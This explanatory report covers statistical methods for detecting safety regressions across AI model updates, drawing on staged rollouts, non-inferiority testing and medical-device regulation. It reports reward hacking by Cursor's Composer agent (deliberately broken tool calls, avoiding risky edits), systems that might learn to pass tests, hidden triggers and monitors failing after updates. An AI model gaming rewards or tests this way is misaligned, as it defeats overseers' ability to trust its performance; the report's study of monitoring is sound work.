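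Tracking only the most successful gambler, instead of summing over all of them, gives a procedure similar to CUSUM. According to the review *Sequential change-point detection* (2022), the amount of computation each basic detector needs stays constant, as it does for the classic chart. Analysts can also combine detectors designed for different sizes of change. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) extends the approach to cases where the possible behaviours before and after the change overlap.

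### What a known update date is worth

When the provider announces its updates, the monitor can start new gamblers only on those dates. Suppose it gives half of the original stake to a gambler who bets continuously and 1/52 to each of 26 others, who start betting at successive updates. These 26 bet that the harm rate has risen sharply, to 1 in 5,000 conversations. If the service stays acceptable, the chance that the combined wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, because the stakes still add up to 1.

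This arrangement detects the persistent excess within the year more than 80% of the time, and the bad last version just over three-quarters of the time. Both figures are lower than those for the parallel counts, but the monitor can check the results at any time and continue past the end of the year. The stake for new versions runs out after 26 updates. A monitor who expects more updates has to give each version a smaller share of the stake, or accept a limit on how often false alarms occur instead of on the probability of ever having one.

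If the provider doesn't announce updates, the monitor might have to allow for a change on any day of the year. The same half stake would then be split among 365 gamblers instead of 26, and each would have to multiply its share by a factor 14 times as large to raise the alarm alone. Publishing the date of an update therefore makes outside monitoring more sensitive, even if the provider doesn't say what changed.

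### Comparing the new version directly with the old

Serious harms are too rare for any of these designs to judge a version within days. Test prompts provide evidence much faster, because every reply receives a score. Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, send the same prompts to an old and a new version and have a program score each reply between 0 and 1 for a trait such as toxicity. A small neural network learns from earlier replies how the two sets of scores differ, and bets on the next pair:

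new wealth = old wealth × (1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / e^ε

Here b and b′ are the scores of the old and new versions, and φ is the network's bet, which stays between −½ and ½. The tolerance ε is the largest shift the tester will ignore. If the true difference is within the tolerance, the gambler's expected wealth does not grow, so the 5% limit still applies.

The researchers fine-tuned three small open models to remove their safety training and saved ten altered copies of each. For Llama 3, the test detected even the least altered copies almost 80% of the time with up to 2,000 samples, and it needed fewer samples to detect larger changes. When both sets of replies came from the same model, the test raised false alarms less than 5% of the time.

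In another experiment, training Llama 3 on ordinary tasks, such as describing code and translating, raised its toxicity. One of the resulting models differed more from the original than a model that had been deliberately trained to refuse less. The test flagged all five of these models when the tester set the tolerance to the difference that new sampling settings would cause, but few or none when the tester set it much higher.

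Such a test can show within a few hundred prompts that an update needs attention, but it cannot rule out rare harms. Richter and colleagues note that it can miss highly isolated changes, such as a hidden trigger that ordinary prompts never activate. It also needs a reliable scoring program, which testers do not yet have for complex behaviours such as deception. If the monitor repeats the test at every update, false alarms accumulate as before.

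Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, propose a simpler measure of drift between consecutive versions, which is the share of requests that the two versions handle differently:

D = P(gₜ(x) ≠ gₜ₊₁(x))

The function g gives the type of outcome a version produces for request x, such as answering, declining, passing the case to a person or authorising an action. Unlike the negative flip rate, D counts changes in both directions. If, out of 1,000 requests, the new version answers 20 that the old one declined and declines 20 that the old one answered, D is 4% and the provider has 40 cases to inspect.

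A positive D may reflect an improvement, and D does not capture a change from a safe answer to a dangerous one. Randomness can also make D positive. If a system declines a certain request nine times out of ten, two runs of that request will differ 18% of the time. Testers should therefore start, as Kaplan does, by comparing two runs of the same version. Abbas and colleagues recommend using both a permanent set of requests, to check whether old behaviour has survived, and a fresh set that reflects changes in use. They report no experiments with this proposal.

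An update can also make the monitors themselves less reliable. Some safety monitors are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, and new training may change the signals they learned to recognise. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) points out that researchers usually test these monitors on the same model they built them for.

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) discusses a related method. It runs an e-process while a model is writing an answer and stops the answer if failure looks likely. The method uses a calibration sample to learn how scores differ between good and bad answers. If that sample came from the old version of the model, the guaranteed limit on false alarms may not hold for the new one. A provider may therefore have to recalibrate a monitor after an update even if it does not restart the count of harms.

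### Staged rollouts

Software companies faced a similar problem before chatbots became common, because they release changes constantly and cannot find every fault in advance. They usually use a staged rollout, in which a small share of users receives the new version first. If nothing goes wrong, the company increases the share.

Netflix calls the first stage a canary test. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) describes how the company randomly assigns some users to the new version and others to a copy of the old one. Netflix's engineers had been repeating tests designed for a single analysis to try to catch faults early in the experiment. This produced too many false alarms, so the company introduced always-valid tests.

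In one trial of the new method, a software bug stopped some devices from playing videos, and the test detected the drop in successful starts after about 11 seconds. In another, it detected slower video starts after 65 seconds. The older method would have taken at least half an hour. The new test also ends when it can show that any difference is smaller than a tolerance chosen in advance. Without such a rule, a test of a harmless update might never finish.

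Netflix could work this fast because people press play all the time. Suppose a chatbot provider divides traffic equally between an old version that causes harm once in 200,000 conversations and a new one that causes it once in 50,000. A gambler betting on which version will cause the next harm would need about 16 harms on average to multiply their starting money by 20, which means reviewing about 1.3 million conversations. Canary tests are therefore good at catching faults that affect many users, but most will end too early to detect a change in rare harms.

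The old version runs alongside the new one as a control, so seasonal changes in use affect both groups. For events that accumulate slowly, Lindon and colleagues suggest comparing each version's share of the events, which remains valid when the overall rate varies. Lindon and Kallus later developed a comparison for adverse events, such as crashes and calls to customer support, that stays valid however often the results are checked (*Anytime-Valid A/B Testing of Counting Processes*).

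*Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (Zhao, Liu and Deb, 2019) describes an automatically expanding rollout designed by Uber's engineers. In one example, the new feature goes to 1%, 5%, 20%, 50% and then 100% of users over five days. Until the last day, an equally large group keeps the old version. An always-valid test runs throughout, and the system can expand, hold or reverse the rollout. At 100% no comparison group remains, so detecting harms that appear later requires a different kind of monitoring.

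The Uber team also found that treating every observation as independent produced too many false alarms, because one person can generate many observations. They corrected for this by dividing users into groups and measuring how much the result changed when they left out each group in turn. A chatbot provider would need a similar correction, since one user with a successful attack might produce dozens of harmful conversations.

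By 2025 Uber had added shadow testing, in which a new model processes live requests alongside the old one but users never see its output. Uber's *Raising the Bar on ML Model Deployment Safety* reports that more than 75% of critical online uses had shadow testing, and that Uber then released new models to a small share of traffic, with automatic rollback. Shadow testing would let a chatbot provider inspect a new version's first reply without exposing anyone to it. It could not show how the user would have responded to that reply, so it is less useful for harms that develop over a long conversation.

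*Safe Velocity* (Xia, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2019), from Microsoft, recommends combining controlled experiments with releases to successively larger groups of users. *Safe Evaluation and Rollout of AI Models* (Burns, 2025) draws on Microsoft's work on Azure Copilot to explain why this is harder for language models. A new model or prompt usually makes some answers better and others worse, so engineers have to judge the combined result over many conversations. An automatic rollback needs a clear signal, and the company has to decide beforehand which losses are unacceptable even if the average improves.

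AI companies are adopting some of these methods. InfoQ reports that after the Claude Code faults, Anthropic promised gradual rollouts, soak periods (time for problems to appear before a wider release) and broader tests of each model whenever a system prompt changes. A soak period of a few days would help with faults that many users notice, like those in Claude Code. In the chatbot example, even the two weeks between updates are too short to reveal a fourfold rise in serious harm.

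### Systems that learn while in use

Some systems change too fast for even a short soak period. One example is Tab, the model in the coding tool Cursor that suggests a programmer's next edit. Cursor trained it on whether users accepted its suggestions. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that the model handled more than 400 million requests a day, and that releasing a new checkpoint and collecting the data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

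Cursor then applied the method to Composer, its coding agent. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle that takes about five hours. The company collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, turns users' reactions into rewards, adjusts the model's weights and runs tests. If the tests show no significant decline, it releases the new checkpoint. In an A/B test, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. These figures measure usefulness, and Cursor did not publish comparable figures for safety.

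Composer also learned to exploit its rewards. Cursor originally discarded examples in which the agent called a tool incorrectly, so the agent learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which spared it a penalty. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits, because Cursor never penalised it for code it did not write. Cursor noticed the second problem by monitoring the agent's behaviour, and says that its editing rate would have fallen sharply without a correction. A user might welcome any one of those questions, so reviewers reading single conversations could easily have missed the trend.

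A system that saved a checkpoint every five hours would have about 1,750 versions a year. Reviewers who read 20,000 conversations every two weeks would see only about 300 from each version. If they found no serious harm in those 300, they could conclude only that the version's rate of serious harm was probably below 1 in 100 conversations. Testing each version once, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, would produce about 88 false alarms a year. Restarting the count at each checkpoint is therefore useless for detecting rare harms, and monitoring has to rely mainly on the continuous count.

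Cursor tests a fixed checkpoint before releasing it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) considers systems whose weights would change during use, with no separate release to test. Such a system might learn that people who object to a refusal usually have a good reason, and gradually refuse less, without anyone attacking it. Constant testing could backfire, because the system might learn from the tests how to pass them. According to the article, learning of this kind had not yet reached the most capable models on a large scale as of January 2026.

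The article suggests four responses:

- drift bounds, which trigger a new evaluation when the system moves too far from the state that evaluators tested
- logs of what the system learned in use
- separation of the parts that learn from the parts responsible for safety
- continuous certification, in which regulators can see the system's behaviour as it changes

It acknowledges that none of the four is fully developed. The test by Richter and colleagues could serve as a simple drift bound, with its tolerance as the permitted distance, but only for behaviour that a program can score. Update logs are the most practical option for a company that already releases discrete checkpoints. They would let investigators trace a harm to the checkpoint that caused it and to that checkpoint's training data. Separating safety from learning is harder, because current models store both in the same weights.

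For much simpler models, statisticians can prove something about the updating procedure itself, so that each new version need not be tested separately. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian logistic regression for online recalibration and revision of risk prediction models*, put a small adjustable layer on top of a medical prediction model. The layer updates after each patient or batch of patients, and can return to the original model's predictions if its changes do not help. Their safety measure, Type I regret, is the average amount by which the updated model's prediction error exceeds that of the original. They prove that, apart from constants, it grows no faster than

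(d / T) × ln(1 + T/d)

where d is the number of adjustable values in the layer and T is the number of patients. With two adjustable values, this expression falls from 0.079 after 100 patients to 0.002 after 10,000. The result holds even if the patients change in unexpected ways or the underlying model gets worse.

The researchers tested the method on 108,002 hospital admissions, predicting which would end in a diagnosis of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They combined the original model with one that they retrained regularly. Given one patient with the disease and one without, the combination assigned the higher risk to the patient with the disease 92.5% of the time, compared with 90.4% for the original. The retrained model alone did about as well on this measure, but its predicted risks were less accurate and it came with no guarantee.

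The proof does not extend usefully to language models. With 1,000 adjustable values, the expression is still 0.24 after 10,000 patients, and a language model has billions. The method also needs the correct outcome for each prediction, which a hospital can often obtain but a chatbot provider usually cannot. Even for the medical model, the guarantee covers only the average over time. In simulations, a sudden bad update made predictions worse for a while before the method recovered, and a group of patients could do worse throughout while the average improved.

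## Can many small, acceptable updates add up to a large loss of safety?

Suppose a chatbot refuses 98% of harmful requests, and its provider approves any update that lowers the refusal rate by no more than half a percentage point from the previous version. Every update can pass this check, yet after 20 updates the chatbot could refuse only 88%. It would then answer 12% of harmful requests, six times the original 2%. In The Future Society's count, updates came every two and a half weeks on average. At that pace, 20 updates would take just under a year.

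A steady decline is the worst case. If each update were equally likely to raise or lower the refusal rate by half a point, gains and losses would mostly cancel out, and the typical change after 20 updates would be about 2 points. A steady decline requires pressure in one direction, which an approval rule can create. A provider that accepts a small loss of safety in return for a more helpful or cheaper chatbot will keep approving updates that make this trade.

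### Non-inferiority tests

Testing a new drug against a placebo is often unethical when an effective treatment already exists. Researchers can instead run a non-inferiority trial, which checks whether the new drug is worse than the standard one by more than a set amount, called the non-inferiority margin. Doctors may accept a small loss of effectiveness if the new drug has other advantages, such as fewer side effects. According to *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, regulators expect the margin to preserve part of the standard drug's effect, typically at least half, and to be no larger than the biggest clinically acceptable loss.

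For the chatbot, a tester would calculate a 95% confidence interval for the difference in refusal rate between the two versions, and approve the new one only if the interval rules out a loss of more than half a percentage point. If the versions are equally safe, the tester needs about 12,300 replies from each to have an 80% chance of approving the update. With a test of that size, an update that loses a quarter of a point passes a little over a quarter of the time. If the provider only checked that the measured rate had fallen by less than half a point, the same update would pass about nine times in ten. The formal test slows the decline but doesn't stop it, because 20 approved updates that each lose a quarter of a point still bring the refusal rate down to 93%.

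*Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?* (Beryl and Vach, 2011) describes how small losses can add up in medicine. A slightly inferior treatment becomes the standard for the next trial, and treatments get worse over several generations. Statisticians call this bio-creep, and it is a particular concern for heart stents and valves. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins* notes that trials of these devices often set relative margins above 1.5, so a new device could pass with a complication rate 50% higher than the old one's. Two such steps would allow a rate 2.25 times the original.

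### Simulating a long series of updates

*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) examines whether bio-creep could affect medical prediction software. FDA was then considering whether to let manufacturers update such software under a procedure it had approved in advance, without a new review each time. The paper treats approval as a long sequence of hypothesis tests. At each step of its simulations, a developer proposes a new model, and new patient data arrive.

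They scored each model on sensitivity, the share of sick patients it flags, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it correctly clears. An update was acceptable if it improved at least one measure and reduced neither by more than five points. They counted an approval as bad if the new model failed this standard against any previously approved version, including the oldest. They compared six policies:

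- approve every update
- approve no updates
- compare each update with the latest approved version, using a 5% significance level
- compare each update with the original version, at the same level
- compare each update with all approved versions, and limit the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 in any window of 15 steps (BAC, for "bad approval count")
- make the same comparisons, but let the developer earn more error budget by proving that a version is better than the previous benchmark (BABR, for "bad approval and benchmark ratios")

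BAC and BABR test a new model against approved versions, starting with the oldest, and stop at the first failure, so comparing it with many versions does not use extra error budget. Under BAC, each proposed update uses part of the budget, and the developer can reuse that part once the test has left the 15-step window.

In the first simulation, each proposed model was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated from one update to the next. Each update was acceptable compared with the version before it, but together they made the model worse on both measures. The table gives averages over 50 runs of 200 steps. The researchers left out the policy of approving every update, which would have produced a useless model.

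| Policy | Versions approved, including the original | Final sensitivity | Final specificity | Highest average number of bad approvals in a window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 1.0 | 78.8% | 78.7% | 0 |
| Compare with latest version | 9.9 | 71.5% | 71.9% | 1.18 |
| Compare with original version | 2.2 | 77.9% | 77.8% | 0.06 |
| BAC | 2.0 | 77.8% | 78.1% | 0 |
| BABR | 1.9 | 77.7% | 78.2% | 0 |

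Comparing each version with its predecessor cost about seven points on both measures, although the margin for any single update was five. The policies with error control approved about one update each and made no bad approvals. (With only 50 runs, the true chance of a bad approval in a run could still be as high as 6%.)

Comparing with the original version worked almost as well here, but failed in another simulation, where the proposed models improved for 15 steps and then alternated between ten steps of decline and ten of improvement. The original model scored only 69.7% on both measures, so later models could lose most of their gains and still pass. Comparing with the original approved 43 versions on average, with up to 6.3 bad approvals in a window, and ended at 74.9%. BAC and BABR ended at 79.9%, and comparing with the latest version ended at 80.1%.

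Error control also delays good updates. When each proposal was four points better than the current model, average sensitivity over the whole period was 79.0% if every update was approved, 77.1% with comparison to the latest version, 75.7% with BABR and 75.3% with BAC. All four finished at about 80% in the paper's table, although the text gives a final gap of four points between BABR and comparison with the latest version. In a simulation where the developer retrained a model as data accumulated, sensitivity averaged 82.5% with BAC and 92.2% with every update approved, though both finished above 95%. Under BAC, patients would have spent much of that time with a model worse than the best available.

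Feng, Emerson and Simon conclude that an automatic policy cannot control errors forever without losing much of the benefit of good updates. They suggest that experts review the software thoroughly every couple of years, with automatic approval of updates in between. The researchers designed the proposed updates in their simulations themselves, so the results show how bio-creep can happen but not how often it does. In the repeated safety tests described earlier, chatbot scores moved in both directions rather than declining steadily.

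### Using the same test for many versions

These policies need new data for every test. Collecting enough is expensive, so developers are tempted to reuse one test set, and they learn something about its particular contents from each result. A developer who keeps every change that raises the score may end up with a model that does well on those cases and worse on others.

*Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022), a collaboration with FDA statisticians, simulated an extreme case in which the original model was already the best possible, so any change would make it worse. A simulated developer tried 50 changes on the same 100 test cases, learned only whether each one passed, and made further changes in the same direction as those that did. Testing each change at the 10% significance level approved at least one worse model 75% of the time.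 Accuracy was measured by AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk score to a patient with the condition than to one without it. By the end, the tests implied that AUC had risen by at least 0.02, but it had fallen by 0.025 on average.

Reporting only a pass or a fail limits what the developer can learn, but the developer can still use these results to guide the next attempt. With 15 updates, the developer could reach any of 32,767 tests, depending on which earlier updates passed. The simplest correction divides the error budget equally among all these tests. With a 10% budget, an update would pass only if its result had less than about a 3 in a million chance of occurring by luck.

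The researchers developed less wasteful corrections. When an update passes, its share of the error budget goes to later tests. The developer can also describe in advance how it expects to update the model, which makes the test more sensitive if the actual updates stay close to that plan. In a simulation with 800 test cases and mostly good updates, the simplest correction approved an average of two out of 15 updates and ended with an AUC of 0.75, while the best new method approved 5.5 and ended with 0.80. The new methods also did better on hospital records, where the task was to predict dangerous drops in blood pressure, but by a smaller margin.

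If a provider tunes one version of a chatbot after another on the same safety questions, the chatbot could keep scoring 98% on them while refusing a smaller share of harmful requests outside the test.

### Medical devices cleared by comparison

The United States has decades of experience with approval by comparison. Most medium-risk medical devices reach the market through a process called 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, the predicate. The new device rarely needs a clinical trial, and the predicate may have reached the market in the same way. Lefkovich and Rothenberg (2023), in *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process*, explain how small differences can accumulate until a device hardly resembles the one for which scientific evidence exists.

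*Left to Their Own Devices* gives the example of a test that FDA cleared in 2008 for identifying where in the body a tumour began. Its predicate was software that helps diagnose autoimmune disorders, and that software's predicate was a 1995 system for detecting illegal drugs. All three used a computer to compare a sample with a database.

*The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* (Zargar and Carr, 2018) traced the predicates of 77 meshes that FDA cleared between 2013 and 2015. Predicates are the earlier devices to which a new device is judged substantially equivalent. The chains went back seven generations on average and included 400 earlier devices. Of these, 97% descended from just six meshes sold before 1976, when US law did not yet require evidence that such devices were safe and effective. Among the 74 new meshes with known predicates, 12 descended from meshes that had been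 recalled for flaws in design or materials. A descendant may not share its ancestor's flaw, and the public records rarely contain enough detail to check.

Medical AI already depends on such chains. In 2024, the FDA authorised 168 devices that use machine learning, 159 of them through 510(k), according to Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*. The typical predicate had been on the market for only 2.2 years, and more than a third of the predicates did not use machine learning.

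The process has a reasonable defence. Lefkovich and Rothenberg accept that laboratory tests usually control the risk from small changes. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* found recalls for 10.7% of the devices that FDA cleared through 510(k) between 2008 and 2017, and for 27.1% of those that went through full premarket approval. Most devices cleared by comparison have therefore avoided a recall, but the lower rate doesn't show that comparison is the safer method, because full approval is for the riskiest devices.

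### Fifty changes to a pacemaker

Pacemakers and implantable defibrillators need full approval, with clinical data, but manufacturers can then change them by filing supplements, most of which need no new trial. Rome, Kramer and Kesselheim (2014), in *FDA approval of cardiac implantable electronic devices*, counted 77 original approvals and 5,829 supplements between 1979 and 2012, with a median of 50 supplements for each original. Of these supplements, 37% changed the device's design. They looked more closely at 64 supplements from 2010 to 2012, of a type that often involves significant design changes, and found new clinical data in only 15.

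The devices that FDA approved through supplements include Medtronic's Sprint Fidelis, a wire that connects a defibrillator to the heart. Some of these wires fractured, which could cause unnecessary shocks or stop the defibrillator from working. By October 2007, when Medtronic recalled the wire, doctors had implanted about 268,000 worldwide. Diagnostic and Interventional Cardiology (2007) reported that 97.7% were still working after 30 months, compared with 99.1% of another Medtronic wire, the Sprint Quattro. The difference was not statistically significant at the time, but the Sprint Fidelis had failed about two and a half times as often. A panel of doctors later identified 13 deaths in which a fracture was a possible or likely cause, according to Medtronic's *Sprint Fidelis® Model 6949 Lead Performance*.

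The case shows the danger of approving a new design without new clinical data. It is weaker evidence of a gradual decline in safety, because a single design change could have caused the fractures.

Rome said in Harvard Medical School's *New study by HMS student evaluates FDA approval of cardiac devices* that supplements let patients benefit from useful new technology sooner. Many supplements are also minor. Dubin, Enriquez and colleagues (2023), in *Risk of Recall Associated With Modifications to High-risk Medical Devices*, studied 10,776 supplements to 373 high-risk devices of all kinds. About two-thirds concerned manufacturing processes such as sterilisation, and 15% changed the design or components.

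They also found that each additional supplement per year was associated with a 28% higher risk of recall. The changes may not have caused the recalls, since widely used devices may attract both more changes and more problem reports. Half of the recalled devices were first recalled within 1.9 years of the original approval. At the typical rate of 2.5 supplements a year, a device would have had only about five by then, so a long accumulation of changes probably does not explain most first recalls.

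### How to limit the total loss

The most direct protection is for the provider to compare every later version with a fixed reference version that has been fully assessed. *Efficient Delivery of Investigational Antibacterial Agents via Sustainable Clinical Trial Networks* recommends the equivalent for antibiotics, with one high-quality drug as the comparison in every trial. The U.S. Code has a similar rule for devices with pre-approved change plans, under which only the version from before the planned changes can serve as a predicate. The provider has to keep the reference version in working order, including its filters and system prompt. The second simulation showed that a fixed reference protects later improvements only if the provider also compares new versions with the best one so far, which means rejecting more updates.

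A cumulative margin limits the total loss since the last full assessment, for example to two points. The provider could divide this margin equally among 20 updates, but testing each one to within a tenth of a point takes about 308,000 replies from each version. Comparing each new version directly with the reference, using the full two-point margin, takes only about 770. The disadvantage of direct comparison is that earlier updates can use up the whole margin, so that the provider must reject a more useful later one.

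Wrong approvals build up over a series of tests just as false alarms do, so the error budget has to cover all 20 updates together.

Fresh test questions prevent a provider from tuning its system to familiar ones. For the half-point test, 20 updates would require writing and checking almost 250,000 new questions. In *Safe Algorithmic Change Protocols for Modifications to AI/ML-based Software*, FDA acknowledges that a new dataset for every change is not always practical. A provider could compromise by hiding the test questions from its developers, telling them only whether a version passed, and regularly replacing some of the questions.

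Periodic full reassessment can find problems that the routine tests do not cover. Feng, Emerson and Simon suggest an interval of a couple of years, which is too long for a chatbot that changes every two and a half weeks. The chatbot would go through about 40 updates in that time, enough to lose 20 points at half a point each. A better schedule would require a reassessment after a set number of updates, or when the measured loss from the reference reaches a limit. Each reassessment takes experts' time and may delay a release.

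Such delays can also cause harm. Suppose a chatbot receives 10,000 harmful requests a week and answers 2% of them. An update that halved this share would prevent 100 harmful answers a week, so delaying it by four weeks would allow 400 more. Wrongly approving an update that raised the share by half a percentage point would add 50 a week until someone noticed. Providers should therefore have a faster route for updates that fix a known danger, and test those updates more fully after release.

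None of these tests is large enough to detect a gradual rise in very rare harms, so the provider still needs the continuous count across all versions.

### When the reference version is out of date

A comparison with an old version can mislead when conditions have changed. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that earlier methods for preventing bio-creep can control errors only if the data come from the same population throughout. Feng, Emerson and Simon had already tested what happens when the population changes. In one simulation, conditions rose and fell in a cycle, and the proposed models were worse on average but looked better at certain times. BAC approved some of them and ended with a sensitivity of 63.3%, compared with 77.3% for never updating. Averaged over the whole period, the gap was 2.5 percentage points.

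Attacks on chatbots also change. A reference version that refused 98% of harmful requests when it was new might refuse only 90% of those that people send two years later. A new version that also refuses 90% would pass a comparison with the reference version, even though the share of harmful requests that get answered has risen from 2% to 10%. A provider therefore needs an absolute minimum, such as refusing at least 97% of a regularly updated set of requests, as well as a margin relative to the reference version.

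The reverse mistake is to compare the new version's score on today's requests with the reference version's score from two years ago. If the new version refuses 94% of the harder requests, it may look four points worse when it is four points better. To avoid this, the provider should run both versions on the same current questions. OpenAI's two very different hate scores for GPT-5.5 Instant show how much changing the test can change the score.

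Some new features have no counterpart in the reference version. A chatbot without a web browser gives no baseline for attacks hidden in web pages, so the provider has to set an absolute standard for that hazard and assess it from scratch.

The provider will eventually need a new reference version, and replacing the old one can restart the decline, though more slowly. If it chooses a new reference each year and each is two points worse than the last, the total loss after five years is ten points. BABR avoids this by requiring every new benchmark to be better than the previous one. *A victim of its own progress*, a 2026 article on migraine trials, recommends basing margins partly on the comparison drug's original placebo trials, not only on its later head-to-head trials. For a chatbot, the provider could set the permitted loss once, measure it from the first fully assessed version, and keep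 that limit when it replaces the reference. Losses could also build up under the EU's rules for "similarly safe" models if each model served as the reference for the next.

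## What can be borrowed from trials that change while they run?

In an adaptive trial, researchers use the results so far to change the design, for example by dropping a dose that is doing badly. FDA's *Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2019) limits the term to trials in which researchers plan the possible changes in advance and base them on data from the trial's own patients. ICH's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), from the council where regulators and drug companies agree on common standards, uses nearly the same definition.

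ICH released E20 as a draft in June 2025. Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Pharmaceuticals* (2026), which reports on the council's June 2026 assembly, lists only one newly final guideline, on good clinical practice. The next assembly was due in November. Until ICH adopts a final version of E20, regional guidance such as FDA's remains valid.

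The table shows what such trials may change. The chatbot examples are illustrative.

| What may change | Example in medicine | Counterpart for a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Number of patients | A trial of a drug for head injuries grew from 400 patients to 450 | Reviewers read more conversations |
| When the trial stops | A heart-failure trial ended after its third interim analysis because the new drug was clearly better | The provider ends a test early or withdraws the new version |
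| Doses or treatments | A vaccine trial began with three dose formulations and continued with one | The provider tests three system prompts and keeps one |
| Who may join | Enrolment narrows to the patients most likely to benefit | The provider offers a feature only to some users |
| Allocation | New patients become more likely to receive the treatment that is doing better | More traffic goes to the version with fewer failures |

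ICH expects researchers to make few adaptations and to justify each one. *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports drug companies' objection that justifying an adaptive design seems to take more effort than justifying a conventional one. AI providers, by contrast, usually decide for themselves whether a change needs any justification.

### Why the rules come first

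If researchers choose a trial's final size after looking at its interim results, then analyse it as if they had planned that size all along, they can more than double the chance of a false positive, according to the FDA. If they pick the best-performing of several doses halfway through, that dose's early results exaggerate how good it is, because part of its lead is luck.

The same thing happens when a provider picks the best of several candidate versions. If five system prompts all make a chatbot refuse 98% of harmful requests, and the provider tests each on 1,000 requests, the best of the five will score about 98.5% on average. The winner appears to cut failures by a quarter, even though all five prompts work equally well. The provider can avoid this error by testing the winner again on new requests.

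When researchers write the rule down first, statisticians can calculate how often it would lead to a wrong conclusion and correct for that. One method divides the trial into stages and combines them with weights that the researchers fix in advance:

Z = √w × Z₁ + √(1 − w) × Z₂

Z₁ and Z₂ measure how much the treated group differed from the control group in each stage, and w is the weight on the first stage. If the treatment has no effect, each score follows a standard normal distribution and exceeds 1.96 2.5% of the time. This holds for Z₂ even if the first stage's results determined how many patients to recruit for the second, because those patients are new. The combined score therefore has the same 2.5% error rate.

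ICH generally recommends methods that stay valid when a committee departs from its planned rule. For example, a committee might plan to continue with the more effective of two doses and then find an unexpected safety problem with it.

A monitoring board could treat two successive versions of a chatbot as two stages, each compared with a control group that uses a fixed reference version. The 2.5% limit on false alarms would still hold if neither version were more harmful than the reference. But an alarm would show only that at least one version is probably more harmful. With equal weights, scores of 2.5 for the old version and 0.5 for the new one combine to 2.12, which is enough to raise the alarm even though nearly all the evidence concerns the old version, which the provider has already replaced.

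ICH also asks researchers to check whether results differ before and after an adaptation, and to consider whether each stage has enough data to detect a difference. An AI version that lasts two weeks often provides too little. If reviewers read 20,000 conversations with each version and found 8 serious failures with one and 16 with the next, the doubling could still be due to chance (p = 0.15).

Adaptive trials can also stop too soon to learn about harm. FDA warns that stopping a trial early because the drug works leaves fewer patients in whom to look for side effects, so the need for safety data may limit how early researchers can look at the results. Researchers designed one rotavirus vaccine trial to include up to 100,000 infants because they were looking for a rare and serious bowel condition. An A/B test that ends as soon as users prefer the new chatbot has the same weakness, and users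 in OpenAI's A/B test liked the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

FDA is concerned that trials that increase the dose quickly may give patients a dangerous dose before delayed harms appear in those who received a lower one. A rollout that reaches every user within five days carries a similar risk for harms that take weeks to develop, such as emotional reliance on a chatbot.

### Who sees the results

Both guidelines strongly recommend keeping interim comparisons from the people who run the trial. Under ICH's draft, a separate group of statisticians prepares the comparisons, and only that group and the monitoring board see them. The board then recommends an adaptation to sponsor staff who do not work on the trial, usually without sending them any results.

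One reason to keep interim results confidential is that doctors who hear that a drug looks weak may recruit fewer patients or make less effort to keep them in the trial, and statisticians cannot correct for this afterwards. The other is that if the sponsor has seen the results, regulators cannot easily tell whether a later change to the trial was a response to them.

FDA would allow either the monitoring board or a separate committee to decide on adaptations. A separate committee can include more relevant experts and lets the board concentrate on safety, but the two groups then have to coordinate. Whichever group decides is meant to apply a plan that already exists, and FDA does not want it to look through the results for new things to change.

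A decision to extend a trial can also reveal its interim result, because anyone who knows the rule for extending it can work backwards from the new size. ICH therefore suggests rules with only a few possible outcomes, so that each one reveals little.

An AI developer that both writes the updates and reads the safety data has no such separation. It could release an update just before an unfavourable count reaches its limit, or choose the comparison that makes the new version look best. Staff who grade conversations might be more lenient with a version they helped to build. This can happen without dishonesty, because anyone who has worked on an update for weeks will find it easier to believe that a bad result is noise.

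A provider can't copy the medical arrangement completely, because its engineers need to see failures to fix them. But it can still separate individual failures from the overall comparison. Engineers could receive each harmful conversation as reviewers find it, while a different group, preferably outside the company, counts the failures for each version and applies the stopping rule. Fixing those failures does not spoil later counts, because the next version will be judged on new conversations. But engineers should not see test questions that are reused for every version. The provider should also hide the version from the people who grade the conversations, which takes almost no effort.

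The separation would also make some unplanned changes easier to defend. FDA accepts that changing a trial's design does not affect the validity of the results if the change is based only on information from outside the trial, such as a safety finding in another study. This is hard to prove if the sponsor has seen the interim comparison. A provider might likewise change its rollout schedule because outside researchers had published a new attack. That explanation would be more credible if the people who made the decision had no access to the running comparison.

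### Versions as arms of a platform trial

A platform trial tests several treatments for one disease and may run with no fixed end. Researchers can add a treatment after the trial begins and drop one that does badly. Each treatment group is called an arm, and the treatments usually share a control arm. If four drugs each need 1,000 treated patients and 1,000 controls, separate trials would need 8,000 people, while a platform trial with a shared control arm would need 5,000.

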